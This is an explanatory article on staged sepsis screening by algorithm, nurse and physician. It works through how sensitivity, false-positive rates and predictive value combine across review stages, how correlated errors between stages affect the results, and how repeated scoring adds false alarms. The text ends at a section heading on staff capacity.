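# Sepsis detection by algorithm, nurse and doctor: how staged review changes error rates

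## Sepsis, its early signs and the three stages of review

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so most hospitals screen for it. In many of them, an algorithm first scores patients from their electronic records and flags those with high scores. A nurse then reviews the flagged patients, and a physician decides on treatment.

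One emergency patient in Henderson, Nevada, went through all three stages. Scientific American reported the case as her nurse, Adam Hart, remembered it. The patient was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Hart was listening to the ambulance crew's report on her when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, following protocol, told him to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. When Hart examined her, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Failing kidneys cannot clear a large volume of fluid, and the excess can end up in the lungs. Hart objected and, when the charge nurse insisted, refused. A physician then chose dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead of the fluids.

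The woman may well have had sepsis. If so, the flag was right but the next step in the protocol was wrong for her, and only a physical examination revealed that. But the same review could also have introduced an error. A nurse who examines a patient and finds another explanation for the low blood pressure will sometimes dismiss a true case of sepsis. Evaluating a staged design therefore requires identifying which errors each stage removes and which it adds.

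### The illness and its imitators

Bacteria cause most sepsis, though viruses and fungi can too, and the infection usually starts in the lungs, urinary tract, gut or skin. According to *About Sepsis*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, at least 1.7 million adults and more than 18,000 children in the United States develop sepsis each year. At least 350,000 of those adults die in hospital or leave it for hospice care. The adult figures are dated, as they rest on hospital data from 2009 to 2014. One in three adults who die in a US hospital had sepsis during the stay, though it did not necessarily cause their death.

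The signs of sepsis on the CDC's list are fever or shivering, a fast or weak pulse, shortness of breath, confusion, clammy skin and severe pain. Each has other common causes. Heart failure or a clot in the lung produces breathlessness and a racing pulse, and a new medicine can make an old person confused. Some patients with serious infections never run a fever, and the lack of one may mislead the staff. *Study identifies sepsis symptoms that may affect antibiotic timing*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes research in which patients with fever before arrival had higher odds of timely antibiotics and those with gastrointestinal symptoms had lower odds. "There are times we are going to guess wrong," Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit in Minnesota, told CHEST Physician in *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment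 initiation, antibiotic stewardship*.

No laboratory test is conclusive for sepsis. Blood cultures take a day or more to grow and often stay negative in patients who have it. Lactate, which builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, also rises after a seizure or in liver disease. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose international guidelines are the main reference for treating the condition, calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis and advises against ruling it in or out on any single biomarker or test. The panel found too little evidence to recommend the newer rapid tests of the patient's immune response. It also suggests that clinicians not use procalcitonin, a blood marker that tends to rise in bacterial infection, to decide whether to start antibiotics.

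The value of procalcitonin testing in suspected sepsis is still unsettled. ReachMD's *PRONTO Trial* (2026) describes a randomised comparison in emergency patients with suspected sepsis, where adding a rapid procalcitonin test to a bedside score did not change early antibiotic use but was associated with fewer deaths at 28 days. This is hard to interpret, because the most obvious way for the test to help would be by changing antibiotic use.

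### Which patients delay harms

Review takes time, and how urgent it is depends on how much an hour's delay harms patients. Earlier research estimated that mortality rises 4% with each hour of delay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure, but it is an average, and the effect may vary widely between patients.

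Chanu Rhee of the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute and colleagues looked for those differences in a study that HealthDay (2026) summarised in August. They reviewed 99,667 encounters at nine hospitals, all with adults who came in through the emergency department and were treated for suspected infection. They grouped the encounters by whether the patient was in shock (a failure of the circulation, usually with very low blood pressure) and by NEWS2, the second version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen and alertness. Laboratory results could move a patient into a higher score band.

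Among the 4.9% of encounters with shock, each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with about 1.5 more deaths per 100 patients. There was no association across the remaining encounters as a whole, but the result differed by score. Among patients without shock who scored 7 or more, each extra hour was associated with about 0.4 more deaths per 100. These patients made up 86% of all those who scored 7 or more. Among patients without shock who scored below 7, delay had no detectable association with deaths.

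Two other observational studies at least roughly fit this pattern. In the multicentre study *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, patients with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock died at similar rates whether they were treated early or late, but patients with probable sepsis did better with antibiotics in the first hour. EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk* covers an analysis of 872 emergency patients in France and Spain that linked waits of more than an hour for antibiotics to more deaths within 28 days.

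In all of this work, physicians chose when to treat, so the patients who waited may have differed from those who did not. A trial in Ontario avoided this problem by treating patients in ambulances, where antibiotics are not normally available. According to CIDRAP's *Trial finds no benefit from prehospital antibiotics for sepsis*, paramedics gave 2,048 patients with suspected infection, fever and low blood pressure an injection of either the antibiotic ceftriaxone or a placebo. The ceftriaxone group got its first antibiotic about three hours sooner. In that group, 18.0% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 18.4% in the placebo group.

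At the rate that Rhee and colleagues found for shock, a three-hour difference in when antibiotics start should change the death toll by about 4.5 per 100 patients, but the trial found a difference of 0.4. The comparison is loose, because low blood pressure in an ambulance is a wider category than shock in a hospital and one injection is not a full course of treatment. Still, the trial team suggests that early antibiotics in the older studies may have been a sign of other good care, and the hourly figures are probably best read as upper estimates of how many deaths faster treatment alone can prevent.

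Sepsis guidelines set different antibiotic deadlines for different patients. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition, for anyone with possible septic shock or with probable or definite sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, clinicians may investigate first and treat within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, the panel suggests holding antibiotics back and monitoring the patient. The panel rates the evidence for each of these deadlines as very low-certainty. In England, the guideline from NICE, the national body for clinical guidance, bases the timing on NEWS2 and lets clinicians consider deferring broad-spectrum antibiotics for up to six hours in low-risk patients. Nurses therefore have more time to review some patients than others, and the least time for patients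 in shock.

### Screening rules and case definitions

A screening rule picks out patients who need a closer look. Researchers use a case definition, usually afterwards, to determine who counts as having had sepsis. Studies of sepsis alerts use both, and sometimes borrow parts of one for the other.

The oldest rule still in wide use is SIRS, the systemic inflammatory response syndrome. It has four criteria: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a pulse above 90, a breathing rate above 20, and a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre. A patient who meets at least two screens positive. Many people with influenza or a recent fracture would meet this threshold. The quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or qSOFA, requires at least two of three signs of more serious illness: a breathing rate of 22 or more, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered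 mental state. It raises fewer false alarms than SIRS but misses more patients in the early stages.

Three case definitions recur in the research:

- Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of 2016, requires suspected infection together with new organ dysfunction, meaning a rise of at least two points on a score that grades six organ systems. Researchers use it most, and developers often train algorithms on it.
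- SEP-1 is the quality measure on which US hospitals must report to the federal Medicare programme. It combines suspected infection, two SIRS criteria and organ dysfunction, and it expects staff to complete a bundle of care, including blood cultures and broad-spectrum antibiotics, within three hours of recognition.
- The Adult Sepsis Event is the CDC's definition for counting cases from electronic records. It needs a blood culture, several days of antibiotics and organ dysfunction at about the same time.

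In a 2023 joint statement, several medical societies, including the Pediatric Infectious Diseases Society, called for SEP-1 to be replaced, partly because it covers every patient with possible sepsis and makes too little allowance for other serious conditions (PIDS, 2023). SEP-1 was still the mandatory measure when Dutta and colleagues published in April 2026.

In their data, the number of sepsis cases depended heavily on the definition. They applied computable versions of all three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3 yielded 5,832 cases, the Adult Sepsis Event 3,881 and SEP-1 2,366. The measured accuracy of the algorithm they were testing also changed with the definition. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both rely on cultures or antibiotics that a clinician ordered, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected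 may not be counted. Sensitivity figures based on these definitions can therefore leave out some of the worst misses.

### What the 2026 guidelines ask of hospitals

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends that hospitals run a sepsis improvement programme that includes screening acutely ill, high-risk patients, and it rates the evidence for screening as moderate. As a single screening tool, it recommends NEWS, NEWS2, SIRS or MEWS (a modified early warning score related to NEWS) over qSOFA, because qSOFA is less sensitive, according to NEJM Clinician. The panel in effect accepted more false alarms to miss fewer patients, which means more work for whoever reviews the positive screens. The campaign also suggests, on weaker evidence, a "sepsis huddle" in which a multidisciplinary team meets at the bedside after a positive screen.

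In CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*, a survey of 5,430 US hospitals about their work in 2025, 93% reported a standard process for sepsis screening, which could be a nurse's checklist or an algorithm. Only 42% said they assess the use, usability and impact of their sepsis tools.

A position paper of August 2026 from the Infectious Diseases Society of America and partner societies lists automated sepsis prediction tools among promising strategies that it does not recommend for routine use (summarised in Guideline Central, 2026). The 24-member panel wants further validation first, according to *New multisociety position paper details hospital strategies to close gaps* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026). But hospitals already use these tools. Epic, the records company whose sepsis model Dutta and colleagues tested, told them that, as of May 2025, 125 health care organisations were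 running the model's first version and 78 its second.

### Measuring a screening test

The Mass General Brigham study also supplies numbers for the basic measures of accuracy. Epic's model gave every adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers ran it in silent mode, storing the scores without showing them to staff. To turn a score into a flag, a hospital has to choose an alert threshold, the score at or above which the algorithm flags a patient. At a threshold of 9, and with Sepsis-3 as the definition, the published rates work out to roughly these counts:

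| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 9 or more) | 4,806 | 37,184 | 41,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,026 | 155,478 | 156,504 |
| Total | 5,832 | 192,662 | 198,494 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the test marks as positive, which is 4,806 out of 5,832, or 82.4%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it marks as negative, which is 80.7%. The false-positive rate is the remaining 19.3%. Positive predictive value (PPV), calculated from the top row of the table, is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, which is only 11.4%. The number needed to evaluate is one divided by PPV, so staff would have to check almost nine flagged patients to find one true case.

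A test can be right for about four in five patients with sepsis and about four in five without it, yet still be wrong in eight of every nine flags. There were 33 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, so false alarms from a fifth of the larger group far outnumbered correct flags from four fifths of the smaller one. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the test would also miss some of the 4,806 true cases it now flags.

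Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached a respectable 0.89 in this study, but a ward manager cannot tell from that figure how many flags to expect in a night.

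Nurses who review only the flagged patients can reduce the 37,184 false alarms, but they cannot recover the 1,026 patients the algorithm missed, and each true case they dismiss adds to that number. A claim that review "reduces error" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which type of error in the table it means.

### What each stage contributes

The algorithm uses data already in the record. Epic's second version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' charted assessments, medicines, procedures and past use of care. A tool at the University of California San Diego draws on more than 150 variables. Software can rescore every patient in the building four times an hour, which no human team could do. But its scores depend on what staff have measured and entered. When the record had no value for oxygen delivery, for example, the Massachusetts team set the model to treat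 the patient as breathing room air.

Some of what the algorithm detects is the nurses' own concern, reflected in their charting. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check and chart more often. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes a model called CONCERN that uses these patterns to rate the patient's risk of deterioration each hour as green, yellow or red. The first two stages are therefore not wholly independent.

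A nurse at the bedside can gather information that may reach the record late or never, such as the presence of a catheter, mottled skin, or a daughter's comment that her father is not usually this confused. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign relies on physical examination to recognize unstable shock, and lists mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs. A nurse can also repeat a doubtful blood pressure reading in a minute or two, and in many hospitals can draw blood for cultures and lactate under standing orders.

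The third stage is review by the prescriber, usually a physician, who alone can order or withhold antibiotics and drugs that support blood pressure. Giving fluids requires the same judgement. For patients whose sepsis has impaired their circulation, the guidelines suggest at least 30 millilitres per kilogram in the first three hours, which is more than two litres for a person of 70 kilograms, but they also call for clinicians to take the individual patient into account. Under the protocol in Henderson, a flag was enough to start fluids before a physician had weighed in, so a process designed with three stages can have fewer in practice.

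### Where the alert goes

Hospitals differ most in who receives the flag first. At UC San Diego, it goes to the bedside nurse in the emergency department, who decides whether the physician needs to know immediately. The emergency physician Gabriel Wardi said in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* that the hospital chose nurses because they have the most contact with patients and care for no more than four at a time, while a physician may have more than a dozen.

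UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, moved its alerts from the bedside to remote nurses. The Colorado Sun describes a monitoring centre in an office building where intensive care nurses each watch the data of as many as 500 patients. After an alert, the nurse can open the chart and look into the room through a camera. This spares the ward staff interruptions, but the remote nurse cannot feel whether the patient's skin is clammy.

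Other hospitals skip the separate nursing stage and alert the physician directly. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by a group at Johns Hopkins University, comes close to this. According to an article in Scientific American, it adds a note to the patient's record listing the reasons for the warning, and any doctor or nurse who opens the record can see it. Alerting the physician directly removes one stage at which a true case could be dismissed, but it leaves the physician to sort out all the false alarms.

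In the remaining variant, the alert goes to a rapid response team, which hospitals call to patients who are getting worse outside intensive care. The team can examine and treat a patient in one visit, but a hospital has few such teams, and at nine flags per true case they would spend most of their visits on patients without sepsis.

A nurse or physician may also suspect sepsis in a patient whom the algorithm never flagged, whichever route the alert takes. This is the only way to reach the patients in the bottom left cell of the table, and it works only if staff do not take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

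## How error rates combine across stages

In a staged design, a patient is treated for sepsis only if the algorithm flags them, the nurse passes the flag on and the physician agrees. A negative at any stage ends the process. Statisticians call this an AND rule, or "believe the negative". The chain's error rates depend on each stage's error rates and on how often the stages err on the same patients, which is much harder to find out.

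### Three stages in series

The usual starting point is to assume that the stages err independently. For patients with sepsis, this means that the nurse is as likely to recognise a case that the algorithm missed as one that it flagged. For patients without sepsis, it means that a false flag from the algorithm makes a mistake by the nurse no more likely. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the resulting rules for any number of tests. With Se for sensitivity, FPR for false-positive rate and a number for each stage, they are:

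Se of the series = Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃

FPR of the series = FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃

Each added stage multiplies both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate by a factor below one, so both fall. The purpose of review is to reduce false positives, but the lower sensitivity means that more sepsis cases are missed.

This example uses 10,000 hospital encounters, 300 of them with sepsis. The algorithm has a sensitivity of 0.82 and a false-positive rate of 0.19, roughly what Dutta and colleagues measured for Epic's model. The staff rates are assumptions for illustration. The nurse has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, and the physician has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10.

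| After review by | Sepsis, still positive | Sepsis, missed so far | No sepsis, still positive | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 246 | 54 | 1,843 | 12% |
| Nurse | 221 | 79 | 369 | 38% |
| Physician | 210 | 90 | 37 | 85% |

Between the first row and the last, false alarms fall by 98% and missed cases rise by two thirds. The whole chain has a sensitivity of 0.70, lower than any single stage.

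Each successive reviewer also removes fewer false alarms for every true case lost. The nurse removes 1,474 false alarms and loses about 25 true cases, or about 60 false alarms per case lost. The physician in this example is more accurate than the nurse, both for patients with sepsis and for those without it, yet removes only 30 false alarms per case lost because far fewer remain. A fourth reviewer as good as the physician would remove about three per case lost. At some point another check does more harm than good, and that point depends on how much worse it is to miss sepsis than to treat someone who does not have it.

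The order of the stages makes no difference to the products, but it makes a large difference to the work. With the software first, the nurse reviews 2,089 patients and the physician 590. With the nurse first, the nurse would have to review all 10,000. (Whether a hospital has the staff for even 2,089 reviews is a separate matter.)

### From error rates to predictive value

The last column of the table follows from Bayes' rule. If f is the share of patients who have sepsis, then:

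PPV = f × Se / (f × Se + (1 − f) × FPR)

Before any screening, the odds that a patient has sepsis are 300 to 9,700, or about 1 to 32. A positive result at any stage multiplies the odds by that stage's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. This ratio is 4.3 for the algorithm, 4.5 for the nurse and 9.5 for the physician. After positive results at all three stages, the odds are about 5.7 to 1, which is a probability of 85%.

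Agreement between independent sources is therefore strong evidence when the condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and an algorithm each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. A positive from either one puts the probability of disease at only 6.5%, but positives from both raise it to 83.1% if their errors are independent.

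PPV is a poor guide to how many sepsis cases the chain misses, however. Suppose the nurse's sensitivity were 0.70 instead of 0.90. The chain would then miss 136 of the 300 patients with sepsis instead of 90, but the final PPV would fall only from 85% to 82%. A hospital that tracked the share of treated patients who had sepsis would barely notice the additional missed cases.

### A second route to detection

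The 54 patients whom the algorithm never flagged need a parallel path, such as a nurse's own suspicion. With two routes, A and B, a hospital misses a patient only if both routes miss. Under independence, the "either route" rules are:

Se of either route = 1 − (1 − Se of A) × (1 − Se of B)

FPR of either route = 1 − (1 − FPR of A) × (1 − FPR of B)

Sensitivity goes up, and so does the false-positive rate, because a patient without sepsis now has two chances of raising a false alarm.

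If usual care catches half of the 54 cases that the algorithm did not flag, total misses fall from 90 to about 63. Applying the parallel-path formula to all patients, with a sensitivity of 0.5 for usual care, would reduce misses to 45. But that would assume that staff who had just dismissed a flagged patient were as likely as anyone else to suspect sepsis in that patient, so 63 is probably the safer figure.

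The number of false alarms depends on how freely staff suspect sepsis. If staff wrongly suspect it in 2% of the 7,857 unflagged patients without sepsis and start treatment, that adds 157 false alarms to the 37 from the main chain, and PPV drops from 85% to 55%. The hospital can avoid most of this by sending those suspicions to the physician as well. At the physician's assumed rates, only about 16 of the 157 false alarms remain, misses rise from 63 to 64, and PPV is 82%. Letting nurses raise concerns freely therefore adds few errors, provided both routes go to the physician for the final decision.

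Usual care may catch fewer than half of the unflagged cases. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among patients who were positive on the first and less sensitive among those who were negative. The patients the algorithm missed probably include many with no fever and a nearly normal pulse, who are difficult for a nurse to identify too. If usual care caught only a quarter of the unflagged cases, total misses would be about 76.

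### When the stages err on the same patients

Statisticians have a standard way to drop the assumption of independence. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, credit it to a 1985 paper by Vacek. For two stages, it adds one term to each product:

Se of both = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance among patients with sepsis

FPR of both = FPR₁ × FPR₂ + covariance among patients without sepsis

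The covariance measures how much more often the two stages agree than they would by chance. It is zero when the stages are independent and positive when they tend to err on the same patients. For sensitivity, its maximum is the lower of Se₁ and Se₂, minus their product, because the number of patients marked positive by both stages cannot exceed the number marked by the stage that marks fewer. The maximum for false-positive rates is calculated the same way.

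The algorithm's false-positive rate is 0.19 and the nurse's is 0.20, so their product is 0.038. The covariance between their false positives can be as high as 0.152, which would raise the joint rate to 0.19, the same as the algorithm's own. The nurse would then wrongly suspect every patient whom the algorithm wrongly flags, and would remove none of the 1,843 false alarms.

Between those extremes, the result depends on the correlation, which is the covariance rescaled, with zero meaning independence. The next table shows what remains after the nurse's review if the correlation is the same among patients with and without sepsis. In the last row, each covariance is at its maximum.

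| Correlation between algorithm and nurse | Sepsis, still positive | Sepsis, missed | No sepsis, still positive | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 221 | 79 | 369 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 230 | 70 | 749 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 239 | 61 | 1,130 | 17% |
| Highest possible | 246 | 54 | 1,843 | 12% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.25 doubles the false alarms that get past the nurse. A nurse who tends to agree with the algorithm also dismisses fewer of its correct flags, so the review misses fewer true cases. In a parallel design, the effects are reversed. Veterinary researchers noticed this pattern in tests for infections in pigs and cattle. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) explains that positive dependence in specificity makes series testing less specific than independence predicts, and that positive dependence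 in sensitivity makes parallel testing less sensitive.

A hospital would want the two covariances to differ. The ideal reviewer agrees with the algorithm about patients who have sepsis and disagrees with it about those who do not. Under an AND rule, negative correlation among patients with sepsis adds to the misses, because each stage discards cases that the other would have kept. Research on human–AI decisions often treats disagreement as good in itself. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that when the errors of a person and an AI system are negatively correlated, the person can always find a way to combine the two that improves the expected result, but that way may not be the AND rule.

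A hospital that knows nothing about the dependence between the tests can still put limits on the result. Böttcher and colleagues use the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which hold whatever the dependence. For the three stages in the example, the inequalities give between 54 and 99 missed cases and between 0 and 970 remaining false alarms. The estimate of 90 missed cases is therefore at most 9 too low, but the estimate of 37 false alarms could be far too low. The PPV of 85% could also be far too high, since it relies heavily on independence.

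### Why a shared record produces shared errors

Dependence arises when something other than sepsis itself affects both stages. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of a parasitic infection. Heavy infections leave more parasites in the stool, so they are easier to see under a microscope. If a second test also works better in severe cases, the two tests will tend to catch and miss the same patients. Sepsis probably behaves similarly. A patient in shock has abnormal values throughout the record and looks very ill, while a patient in the early stages may show few signs that either the software or the nurse could detect.

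The same thing can happen among patients without sepsis. Suppose that a fifth of them have another condition, such as worsening heart failure, that speeds up the pulse and breathing. The algorithm flags 60% of this group and 8.75% of everyone else, or 19% overall. The nurse wrongly suspects sepsis in 60% of the group and 10% of everyone else, or 20% overall. Even if the two err independently within each group, both are wrong about 7.9% of all patients without sepsis, compared with 3.8% if their errors were independent across all these patients. As a result, 766 false alarms remain after the nurse's review instead of 369.

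*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) finds that hidden factors create the most covariance when they are either present or absent and strongly affect both tests. An error in the patient's record fits that description. The algorithm may flag a patient because someone typed a breathing rate of 32 instead of 22. A nurse who reviews the flag by reading the chart sees the same 32 and has good reason to agree. A nurse who counts the breaths again at the bedside finds the mistake within a minute. Both nurses might average the assumed false-positive rate of 0.20, but the bedside nurse would remove more of the algorithm's false alarms.

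Amin and colleagues measure this with an overlap coefficient, the share of the algorithm's cues (the separate pieces of evidence behind its output) that the person already has. It ranges from zero, when all of the cues are new to the person, to one, when none are. In a hospital, overlap builds up in both directions, because a high score may partly reflect concerns charted by the nurses who are now reviewing it.

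People often treat two pieces of evidence as separate confirmation when they share a source, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. At the third stage, for example, the physician may receive a patient whom both the algorithm and the nurse have marked as positive. If the algorithm and nurse err independently, the chance of sepsis is 38%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 17%. A physician who counts the flag and the nurse's concern as two separate reasons for worry will act as if it were 38%.

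In one mathematical model, an accurate algorithm can be harmful because of correlation neglect, in which people double-count information they share with the algorithm. The net benefit of showing someone the algorithm's output is the value of the new information in it, minus a penalty for combining it badly with what they already know. When overlap is low, the value of the new information outweighs the penalty. When overlap is moderate, a weak algorithm makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, either the person or the algorithm alone would always do better than the assisted person. The model concerns a single decision-maker estimating a continuous quantity, so its thresholds do not carry over to a ward, but the same double-counting could easily occur there.

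Measurements on laboratory tests give some idea of how large the dependence can be. Böttcher and colleagues analysed pairs of tests drawn from nine rapid antibody tests for COVID-19. Among people who had been infected, both tests in a pair were positive about 1.4 times as often as independence would predict. Among people who had not been infected, both were negative almost exactly as often as independence would predict. The second finding is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the tests had specificities of 95% or more, and two tests that are nearly always negative in uninfected people can't agree much more often than chance predicts. A sepsis algorithm that falsely flags 19% of patients leaves much more room for agreement beyond chance.

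*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* reports from simulations that ignoring dependence usually causes only a small bias, even when the hidden factor has a moderate effect. But that study was about estimating the accuracy of tests without a perfect reference test. The tables above show that dependence can greatly change how many false alarms a hospital has left after two stages.

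The simplest solution is to measure the nurse's error rates among patients the algorithm has flagged. The combined sensitivity of the two stages equals the algorithm's sensitivity multiplied by the nurse's sensitivity among flagged patients, however much their errors depend on each other. False-positive rates combine the same way. If 0.90 and 0.20 had been measured this way, the nurse's row in the first table would be exactly right. But the rates would apply only to that pairing of nurse and algorithm, so the hospital would have to measure them again after changing the algorithm or its threshold.

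### Review compared with a higher threshold

A hospital with too many false alarms can raise the alert threshold, which is cheaper than employing reviewers. Like review, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. A second stage is worth having only if it misses fewer cases than a higher threshold would for the same reduction in false alarms.

A nurse's review adds nothing to the algorithm if it uses no information about the patient that the score lacks. A nurse who decided each flag by coin toss would halve the false alarms to about 922 and the true cases to 123, so the PPV would stay at 12%. A nurse who read the algorithm's score and passed on only the patients with high scores would raise the PPV, but the software could produce the same list with a higher threshold.

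A nurse who does have such information can catch more cases with fewer false alarms than a higher threshold would. Dutta and colleagues found that the PPV of Epic's model never passed 50% at any threshold, even at scores that few patients reached. When the model caught about 60% of cases, its PPV was about 20%. In 10,000 encounters with 300 cases, that is 180 true cases and 720 false alarms. Keeping the lower threshold and adding the nurse from the first table gives 221 true cases and 369 false alarms. With a correlation of 0.5, the nurse probably still does somewhat better than a threshold could at the same sensitivity, but the hospital would need 2,089 reviews to raise the PPV from 12% to 17%.

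Researchers can test whether clinicians have information that an algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose grouping patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart and checking whether the clinician's judgement still predicts their outcomes. If it does, the clinician must be using something that the algorithm is not. They also prove that, within such a group, using the clinician's judgement reduces the squared error of the predictions by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, apart from a small approximation term. If that covariance is zero, using the judgement with this method does not improve the predictions.

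They tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin to estimate a patient's risk of needing hospital treatment. The physician's judgement was the decision to admit or discharge. The outcome was an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

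On average, the physicians did no better than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 24%. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have given a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 33%. But at most values of the score, the patients whom physicians admitted were more likely to have a bad outcome than patients with the same score whom they did not admit. The physicians were too cautious overall but still knew things about individual patients that the score did not capture. Nurses' review can therefore be useful even if nurses are no more accurate than a sepsis algorithm.

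The result may not carry over fully to sepsis. A score with nine inputs omits much of what a physician can find in the record, but a modern sepsis model already uses much of that information, so the reviewer can mostly add only what nobody has charted. Amin and colleagues argue that better algorithms will not necessarily change how much the algorithm's evidence overlaps with the clinician's. As long as an algorithm draws on the same pool of data, each improvement adds evidence the clinician already has and evidence that is new to them in about the same proportions. The overlap changes if the pool grows, for instance through new sensors, or if clinicians start to spend their time on different things.

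### Ninety-six scores a day

An algorithm that scores every patient every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions per patient per day, and each one is a chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose that the probability of a false flag is only 0.1% per score. If the scores were independent, the probability of at least one false flag in a day would be:

1 − 0.999⁹⁶ ≈ 9%

After three days it would be 25%. This is the "either route" formula with 96 routes instead of two.

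Successive scores are far from independent, though. The patient's age and diagnoses are the same fifteen minutes later, and the laboratory results usually are too, so a patient who scores just below the threshold at noon will probably do so again at 12:15. False flags therefore cluster in the same patients. As a rough illustration, suppose that the score changes only every four hours. The patient then has six separate chances of a false flag per day instead of 96, and the daily probability falls to 0.6%. For an unknown correlation, the Boole–Fréchet limits on the daily probability are 0.1%, if the same patients are falsely flagged every time, and 9.6%, if no patient is falsely flagged twice in a day.

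*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes bowel cancer testing data from patients in Oxford who took a test for hidden blood in the stool twice. Among the 1,299 people without bowel cancer, the first test was falsely positive in 9.9%. If the two results had been independent, 18.9% would have had at least one false positive. In fact 13.6% did, because the correlation between the two results was 0.48.

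Correlation also limited the benefit of testing again. Sensitivity stayed at 90% after a second test, instead of rising to the 99% expected if the errors were independent, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. With only ten cancers, this is weak evidence, but it fits the general rule that scoring a patient again soon after the last score adds few false alarms and few new cases. Both increase once something in the record has changed.

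Claims about an algorithm's accuracy can mislead if they don't specify whether the rates are per score or per patient. The false-positive rate of 0.19 in the example is per encounter. Dutta and colleagues took each patient's highest score before sepsis began or before discharge, so the rate already accounts for the false positives that accumulate with repeated scoring. If scores were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.22% per score would add up to the same 19% over a single day, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that system as having a specificity of 99.8%.

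Repeated flags affect the human stages as well. A nurse who dismisses a patient at noon may get another flag for the same patient at two o'clock. If the nurse judged each flag afresh, at the rates in the example, two flags would raise the chance of recognising a true case from 90% to 99%, and the chance of wrongly passing on a patient without sepsis from 20% to 36%. A nurse who remembers the patient will probably repeat the earlier judgement, which keeps the two figures closer to 90% and 20%.

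Designers can also require more than one high score before the software raises a flag. Fanshawe and colleagues describe such rules in screening programmes, where a person counts as positive only after testing positive a set number of times. For sepsis, a rule that required two high scores in a row would filter out brief spikes, such as those from a mistaken reading that a nurse soon corrects. It would do little to prevent false flags for a patient with heart failure whose pulse and breathing stay fast all afternoon, and it would delay every correct flag by at least 15 minutes.

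## Staff capacity, delay and the choice of alert threshold

The 2,089 flags in the worked example help patients only if a nurse has time to look at them, but the usual methods for choosing an alert threshold don't account for nurses' time. Dutta and colleagues chose a threshold of 9 to best balance sensitivity and specificity, and 21.2% of encounters reached it. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the same method gave a threshold of 18, which 35.7% reached. Other developers set targets in advance. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, the goals were a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 7%. With either method, a hospital with five nurses on duty would get the same threshold as one with fifty if their patients were alike.

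The best threshold for the whole workflow also depends on staff capacity. If the software flags too few patients, staff have time for more visits but no alerts to prompt them. If it flags too many, visits to patients without sepsis take up time that staff need for patients with sepsis.

### A limited number of visits

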